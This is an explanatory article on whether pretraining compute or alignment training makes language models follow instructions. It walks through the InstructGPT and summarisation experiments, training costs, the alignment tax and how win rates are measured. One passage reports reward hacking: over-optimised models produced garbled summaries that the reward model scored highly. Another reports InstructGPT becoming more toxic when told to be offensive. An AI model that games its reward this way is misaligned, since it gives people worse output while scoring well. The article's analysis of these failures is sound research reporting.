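# Pretraining compute versus alignment training: which makes language models follow instructions?

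## What are pretraining and alignment training?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In alignment training, developers train the same model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better, so that it does what its users ask. Both stages cost money, so a developer with a larger budget has to decide how to divide it between them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and alignment training, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no alignment training. They concluded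 that, at that time, spending more on alignment training was more cost-effective than spending more on pretraining. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what each stage does and how its cost is measured.

### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text, called tokens, are whole words or fragments of words. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Most pretraining text comes from the web. Dolma, an open pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens, takes 85.3% of its content from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages.

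During pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text as input and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. The resulting model is called a base model.

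A base model has learned how documents continue, so it processes an instruction as the start of a document. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's failures partly to this mismatch between predicting web text and doing the task a user wants. In its example, the prompt asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since a page containing one such line may well be a list of exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained it this way in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern", as if the request were text on some random web page.

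Ouyang and colleagues show the same thing in French, where GPT-3 responded to a request for a story about a time-travelling frog by writing three more story requests. They chose their prompts to illustrate this failure, though, and base models do not always fail this way. On another of their prompts, which asked about a piece of code, GPT-3 answered the question roughly half the time.

The wording around a request also matters a lot. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, without changing the model's parameters. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 71.2% with them. So at least some of a base model's apparent lack of ability comes from continuing the wrong kind of document.

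### Counting the cost of pretraining

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a run performs. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains where the 6 comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for 2. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this is a small share of the total in large models.

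GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Because numbers this large are awkward, papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3's pretraining took roughly 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues, who start from the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters, report 3,640.

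The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues used the first pretraining scaling laws, which are curves that predict loss from parameters (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C), to conclude that extra compute should go mostly into model size, with N growing as C to the power 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that N and D should instead grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

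This matters for any comparison that uses GPT-3 as the standard for pretraining. GPT-3 saw only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, and the later scaling laws predict that this model would have had a lower loss. The figure of 20 is somewhat uncertain. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, rechecked the original analysis and got about 20 again, while *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 on two other collections of text, which is still far above GPT-3's ratio.

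### Alignment training, step by step

The recipe behind InstructGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, made alignment training standard. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT) and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. On the web, a request might be followed by another request, but in this training text it is always followed by an attempt to fulfill it.

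Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop training. But people's ratings of its answers kept improving, so predicting good answers and producing them are evidently somewhat different skills.

Imitation needs someone to write each answer, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The next step uses this. Contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, so that one ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability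 that people prefer response a to response b is

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. If people in fact preferred a, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Only differences enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. OpenAI's team shifted them so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

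Then comes the stage that gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The SFT model generates responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person labels anything at this point, because the reward model stands in for the contractors. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts and sampled responses, is

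r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model. The second term penalizes drift from the SFT model, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the method would tend to produce strange text that scores well but reads badly. The reward model was trained only on responses like those of the SFT model, so its scores mean little for very different text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves variety, since the model could otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer. OpenAI's version had another term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, to limit the alignment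 tax, the performance that a model loses on other tasks because of alignment training.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: for any reward r, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Turned round, this expresses the reward through the model itself:

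r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible responses, and nobody can afford to compute it. But it depends only on the prompt, and the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

−log σ( β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

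This is the reward model's loss with the language model in the reward model's place. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO saves compute because it needs no sampling during training, but like RLHF it needs human comparisons or some substitute for them. Its inventors tested it only on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, later used it on a model with 405 billion parameters.

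### Checkable answers and the rest of post-training

The same recipe ends with a different kind of training, which its developers named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The objective has the same form, including the drift penalty, but a program replaces the reward model. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and returns a fixed reward if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models. It also identifies a weakness in the most common algorithm, which gives the model no signal when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong.

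A larger limit is that most requests have no answer key. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists creative writing and open-ended dialogue as areas the method does not yet cover. The method can be used for some instruction following, because a program can check whether a reply keeps to a word limit or uses a required format, and Lambert and colleagues trained on constraints of that kind. But such a program cannot check whether the reply was useful to the person who asked.

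Post-training is a wider category than alignment training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for all training after large-scale pretraining on web data. This includes SFT, RLHF and DPO, as well as reinforcement learning whose only aim is more correct proofs or programs.

The parts of alignment training can have opposing effects. In the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model judges the responses, from 30.4% to 49.8%, but accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4% to 59.9%. Training with verifiable rewards then raised MATH accuracy to 67.3% and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate only to 51.4%. This is a single training run, and the pattern is not surprising because the checkable data leaned towards mathematics. Still, it is a good reason to be cautious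 about post-training studies that measure only mathematics.

### Compute, labels and money

Investment in either stage can be measured in three ways. Compute is the easiest to compare, and in 2022 alignment training seemed to need very little of it. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 (0.13% of the pretraining figure) and RLHF took 60 (1.6%).

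Compute is not the only resource that training uses. It also uses human labels, which the petaflop/s-day figures leave out, as Türkoğlu (2026) observes in *Large Language Models*. Pretraining needs hardly any labels. InstructGPT needed written answers to many of its 13,000 SFT prompts and rankings for another 33,000. It also took work to screen and train the contractors and to answer their questions in a shared chat room.

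Compute and human labour can both be measured in money, but the price of an hour of computing has no fixed relation to the price of an hour of a contractor's time. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their data and training runs together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but gave no dollar figure. The balance between compute and labour also depends on the training method. DPO reduces the compute needed but not the labelling. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs almost no human judgements once the problems and their checkers exist, but uses a lot of compute to generate attempts.

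## What did the InstructGPT experiment find?

InstructGPT grew out of an earlier OpenAI experiment that used the same training method on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. The supervised examples cost almost nothing, because Reddit users often add a short summary to their own long posts. The main expense was human judgement, for which OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare roughly 65,000 pairs of summaries.

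The researchers scored each model by how often contractors preferred its summary to the one the poster had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times its size with only supervised fine-tuning won 43%. Size still helped, since a 6.7-billion-parameter model with human feedback won about 70%. These results partly reflect length, because contractors tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. Adjusting for length cut the 70% to 65%. Stiennon and colleagues attributed to length about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter models trained with human feedback and those with only supervised fine-tuning.

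OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, already claimed that, for high-quality models on specific tasks, human feedback was more cost-effective than simply scaling up. The evidence for that was thin. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, but the announcement gives no comparable figure for pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues also acknowledge a missing baseline. Their contractors spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and a fair test would have spent similar hours writing excellent summaries and then fine-tuned a model on those, which they judged too expensive. The supervised models learned instead from summaries Reddit users had already written, so part of the 18-point gap may come from better data rather than from the method.

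Two other results from the summarisation work are relevant to InstructGPT. First, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%, so a larger model could partly make up for fewer comparisons. Second, too much reinforcement learning made the summaries worse. When one heavily optimised model summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to try gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The reward model scored text like this highly, although people disliked it.

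### From one task to many

Ouyang and colleagues applied the recipe to requests from OpenAI's customers. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and gave each the same kinds of training. Most of the prompts came from customers using an early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Of the customer prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were requests for ideas and only 3.5% were classification tasks. At least 96% of the data was in English.

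The prompts for each stage came from different places:

| Stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote most of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning because the project needed prompts before it had a model that people would send instructions to. The total of about 13,000 somewhat overstates their variety, because contractors often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training items from it by choosing different examples for each.

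All three model sizes learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, which makes them easier to compare. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training could be unstable, and reinforcement learning would have needed much more compute. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT learned from a reward model more than four times its size, so its quality depended partly on a larger network.

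The researchers tested the models on 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning only (the 175B SFT model), which the researchers chose as a common baseline because it performed near the middle of the range. The researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the scores reflect a somewhat different standard from the one used in training.

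### What people preferred

The best-known result is that contractors liked the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, better than those of the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many. The published evidence for this is a chart of how often each model beat the 175B SFT model, which the small InstructGPT did more often than GPT-3.

GPT-3 is a weak baseline on its own because it often continues a request instead of answering it. The researchers therefore also tested it with a few-shot prompt, a passage of worked examples placed before the customer's request to show that an answer should follow. Two of them competed to find the best prompt, each spending an hour trying prompts on GPT-3, and the winner was the prompt whose answers got the highest score from the reward model. The small InstructGPT still did better than the prompted GPT-3, but two hours is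 a short search, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

When Ouyang and colleagues compared models of equal size, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71 ± 4% of the time. These percentages measure how often people preferred an answer, not how strongly. The fall from 85% to 71% still shows that a well-chosen prompt closed a good part of the gap without additional training.

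Plain GPT-3 did worst, a few-shot prompt improved it, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved it further, and reinforcement learning did best. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model. That last gain cannot all be credited to reinforcement learning as a method, because this step also added rankings for 33,000 more prompts. The experiment had no SFT model trained on demonstrations that cost as much as the rankings, a baseline that was also missing in 2020.

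The InstructGPT comparison is weaker than the one on summaries in one respect, because the large model that lost in 2022 had no alignment training, whereas the one that lost in 2020 had been through supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter model that had supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning was very cheap, so a developer that already had a 175-billion-parameter model had no reason to skip it. The result is better evidence that skipping alignment training is wasteful than that a small model can replace a large one.

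Contractors also recorded what was right or wrong with each answer. InstructGPT more often attempted the requested task than GPT-3 did, and more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. On tasks that should use only the text provided, such as summaries, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So the preferred model was also better at following instructions in the ordinary sense.

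InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the 175-billion-parameter version offered several theories. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the hedging came from their own instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The model also did worse when a request contained several constraints.

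### Other raters, other prompts, other training data

The contractors who judged the models had also produced the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their individual tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so they had evidently learned more than individual tastes. But the new raters came from the same hiring companies as the original contractors, so their preferences provide little evidence about what other kinds of people would prefer.

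The choice of prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an instruction-following model. Prompts written for GPT-3 typically required it only to continue a document. In an example the researchers made up, the heading "Baby name ideas for a boy" is followed by a numbered list with Alfred, Theo and a blank third entry. On real prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This result is stronger evidence than the main test because the prompts suit the base model.

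To test whether any instruction data would have worked as well, the researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. They used the reward model to pick the best version of each fine-tuned model, which in both cases had been trained on 896,000 examples. The two models did about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. In direct comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4%.

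The FLAN and T0 models' results against the SFT model are more informative, because all three had only supervised training. The FLAN model won 29.8% of those comparisons and the T0 model won 26.8%. The SFT model had learned from about 13,000 demonstrations, repeated 16 times, or roughly 200,000 examples in all. The FLAN and T0 models had each seen almost a million examples, more than four times as many, and still lost. Ouyang and colleagues explain this by the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what their customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic datasets lean towards tasks that a program can score, and their inputs tend to be less varied. For anyone dividing a budget, this means that the benefit of alignment training depends on the kind of examples as well as the number.

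### What did not improve

Ouyang and colleagues measured bias with Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets of sentence pairs that differ in a detail such as a pronoun's gender. An unbiased model would assign equal probability to both sentences in a pair. By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and instructing it to be respectful made it more biased.

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, it produced about as many. When instructed to be offensive, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. All three results are consistent with InstructGPT being better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

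The larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the NeurIPS version they wrote only "more often". The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the model in the famous comparison, did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size, even though people preferred its answers.

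Standard benchmarks show even more clearly how narrow the preference result is. The scores below are for prompts that include worked examples. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a description. SQuAD v2 and DROP test whether it can answer questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. F1 and BLEU measure how closely an output matches a reference answer or translation. Higher is better on every row.

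| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | RLHF without pretraining mix, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On all four tests, the small InstructGPT scored 11 to 23 points below the large GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Alignment training had barely changed the small model's scores, and had lowered the one for translation. People preferred its answers to customers' requests over GPT-3's, but it had not acquired the larger model's abilities.

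### The alignment tax and the pretraining mix

The fourth column of figures shows the alignment tax. Reinforcement learning without any countermeasure lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score by almost 18 points on SQuAD v2 and more than 13 on translation. But accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1% on RTE, a small test of whether one statement follows from another. Ouyang and colleagues worried about the tax partly because people have a reason to use unaligned models if aligned ones are worse at useful tasks.

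OpenAI attributes the problem to training only on customers' tasks. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the model can still translate French. To counter this, the researchers continued some pretraining during reinforcement learning. For each small batch, they calculated one update that would raise the reward and another that would improve the model's prediction of text from GPT-3's original training data. They multiplied the pretraining update by 27.8 and applied the sum of the two. The model trained on eight pretraining examples for every response it generated, or about two million examples in total. "InstructGPT" usually refers to the models trained with this mix.

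As the last column of the table shows, it brought SQuAD v2 back to GPT-3's level and HellaSwag above that level, but DROP and translation recovered only partly. Contractors' preferences hardly changed. Larger losses remained when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. Some of that gap may come from phrasing, since F1 penalises a full sentence when the reference answer is two words long, but the paper's summary, "minimal performance regressions", understates the losses.

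On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers also tried the simpler remedy of strengthening the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, to as much as 100 times its usual strength. The benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, which are far less varied than pretraining text, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require.

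The mix doubled the training time. With half as much pretraining text, the model often got worse at predicting such text as training went on. With four times as much, early tests suggested better ratings from people, but training took several times as long. The mix may also have made the small model less truthful. A program scored the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to TruthfulQA as true 54.6% of the time after reinforcement learning without the mix and 29.7% with it, compared with 31.2% for GPT-3 of the same size. According to the paper's acknowledgements, automatic scoring overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, so the true difference is probably smaller.

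### The cost and the conclusion

Alignment training for the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days in the first stage and 60 in the second, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The second stage included pretraining data, mixed in to preserve what the model could already do. If adding this data increased compute in proportion to training time, it accounted for about half of the 60.

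These figures are for single runs, but the researchers tried five learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the parameters) for supervised fine-tuning at this size and two for reinforcement learning. Even if every trial had been a full run, the total would have been about 145 petaflop/s-days, or 4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. That total leaves out the reward model and the work on smaller models, but these would have to have used a very large amount of compute to bring it close to pretraining. The cost of the contractors' time is a bigger unknown than the omitted compute.

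Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these figures, and from people's preference for the small model, that alignment training was the better investment. They qualified this conclusion, saying it held "right now" and "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

"Right now" meant early 2022, when the comparison model had received no alignment training. The first spending on something neglected often brings the largest return. The experiment measured that first step and didn't include a run with, for instance, twice as many rankings, so it doesn't show how quickly the returns would fall. It is good evidence that a developer in OpenAI's position should have moved from spending almost nothing on alignment training to spending something, but much weaker evidence about a developer that already does a lot of it. Also, a 100-fold difference in parameters doesn't translate directly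 into an amount of pretraining compute.

The other limit is that the result depends on whose tasks were tested. OpenAI had selected its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and most of the customers' prompts asked for writing or ideas. Such tasks have no single right answer, and they suffer most when a base model drifts off the request. Someone who mainly needed French documents translated, and was willing to put a few examples in the prompt, would have done better with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 than with the small InstructGPT that people preferred.

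## What does a win rate measure?

InstructGPT's 85% win rate is the share of comparisons in which contractors chose its answer over GPT-3's. The number depends on the two models, the judges, the prompts and how the researchers counted ties. A developer who wants to use it to divide a budget between pretraining and alignment training needs to know how much it would change if any of these changed.

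### Odds and chains

The Bradley–Terry model, which links a reward model's scores to people's choices between single responses, can also compare whole models. Each model i gets one score, sᵢ. If P is the probability that model i beats model j, the odds of a win, P / (1 − P), are e^(sᵢ − sⱼ). InstructGPT wins 85% of the time against GPT-3, so its odds are 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. Against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, it wins 71% of the time, so its odds are about 2.4. Dividing the first odds by the second cancels InstructGPT's score, so the odds that prompted GPT-3 beats unprompted GPT-3 should be 5.7 / 2.4, or about 2.3. That is a win rate of 70%, or between 63% and 76% given the margins of error in both figures.

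This inference assumes that one score per model holds against every opponent, but other results from the same experiment suggest that this is only approximately true. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the supervised baseline, and the FLAN model won 29.8%. Multiplying the odds predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but Ouyang and colleagues observed 78 ± 4%. For the T0 model, the prediction is 88% and the observed figure is 79 ± 4%. Both predictions are about nine points too high, so the 70% for prompted GPT-3 is only a rough estimate.

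Giving each model a single score also assumes that there are no cycles, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in the preferences of AI judges. When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models at a time, its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on more than 20%, and its preferences depended heavily on the order of the answers. The cycles disappeared when the results were averaged over all instructions, but the gaps between models still did not add up exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time.

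People's votes show something similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. The paper's proposed explanation is that voters comparing near-copies decide on the few details that differ, while a choice between unrelated models is more a matter of taste. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry. The order of models therefore seems fairly dependable, more so than the size of the gaps between them.

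### How many comparisons, and how reliable are the judges?

For a win rate p from n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). A margin of ±3 points at 85% therefore needs

n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 540

and halving the margin takes four times as many. Real comparisons are rarely independent. The same contractor judges many of them, and Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons among several responses to one prompt were "very correlated", so matching that precision would take more than 540 actual judgements. The margin also covers only the luck of the draw. It would be just as narrow if every contractor shared a taste that customers did not.

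Judges also disagree. Two of the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Suppose that one response in each pair is really better, and that each contractor independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726

which gives q ≈ 0.84. On these assumptions, a model whose answers were better every single time would win only 84% of comparisons, and an observed 71% would mean that its answers were better about 81% of the time. A ceiling like this could also explain why the chained odds went wrong, since 87% and 88% both lie above it.

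InstructGPT's 85% against GPT-3 is already at the ceiling. That would mean InstructGPT always gave the better answer, which is hard to believe because it sometimes gave poor ones, such as theories about eating socks after meditating. The weak assumption is that judges err at a fixed rate. Nearly everyone will choose an answer that does the task over one that lists more tasks, but agreement may be little better than chance when both answers are decent poems. Xu and colleagues saw this in their AI judges, which generally kept the same preference more often after the answers were reordered when the models differed more in quality.

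An average agreement rate therefore depends on which pairs people judged. Most of InstructGPT's training comparisons were between responses from its own supervised models, which are probably harder to tell apart than responses from InstructGPT and GPT-3. If the 72.6% comes largely from such pairs, the ceiling for comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 is higher than 84%. Two people can also disagree without either making an error, because they can reasonably want different things from a story.

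### The baseline, the prompts and the ties

A very weak or very strong opponent is a poor baseline for comparing models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the common baseline. They checked each resulting ranking against one built from all possible pairings. With one of the judges, the rank correlation was 0.96 for the best baseline, a mid-level model, and 0.82 for the worst, o3, which was also the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others.

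This also raises the number of comparisons needed. Researchers need 617 informative comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another when it wins 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, more than half of the comparisons are uninformative, so the total rises to 1,372. By this standard, OpenAI's mid-range baseline for its main chart was a sound choice. Unprompted GPT-3 is close to the opposite extreme from o3, so two quite different instruction-following models might both beat it about 85% of the time.

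A win rate depends just as much on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model wins 80% of comparisons on writing and 40% on translation. Its overall win rate is 76% if nine-tenths of the prompts ask for writing and the rest for translation, but 60% if the prompts are split evenly. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly criticizes leaderboards for hiding differences between tasks behind a single rating.

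A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. If a model wins 50 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 30, its win rate is 71% without the ties, 65% with each tie as half a win, and 50% as a share of all comparisons. All three are valid, so a reader has to know which one a paper uses. *Who Defines "Best"?* also reports that ties on leaderboards come more from very easy or objective questions than from the models' abilities. Adding easy questions would therefore pull every win rate towards 50% if ties count as half. In the Arena data, the multiplier of 1.37 that Bakshi and colleagues found between versions of the same model falls to 1.19 when ties count as half wins.

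A win rate also doesn't measure how much better an answer is. A model whose answers are always slightly clearer could beat its rival every time if the judges were careful. Another might solve problems its rival can't on half of the prompts, do slightly worse on the other half, and win only 50%. Bradley–Terry scores do not fix this, because they are calculated from the same wins and losses. If judges grow careless, the scores move closer together even though the answers haven't changed. Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors to rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7, which captures some of the missing information, though one person's 5 may be another's 6. Converting either kind of score into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute requires measuring how that score changes as pretraining compute increases.

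### Public leaderboards in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known leaderboard built on people's preferences. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Voters are better placed to judge than the contractors in OpenAI's test because they know what their own prompts meant, while the contractors had to guess what a customer wanted. But the site does not select voters to represent any population. As *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out, the data reflect people's own decisions to use the site and to vote.

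Arena's software finds the Bradley–Terry scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then puts them on the scale of Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of d points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 would be a lead of about 300 points. Today's leading models are much closer together. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source release of its ranking code, includes a sample table from votes published in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash was tenth with 1061, so Pro would be expected to beat Flash only 59% of the time.

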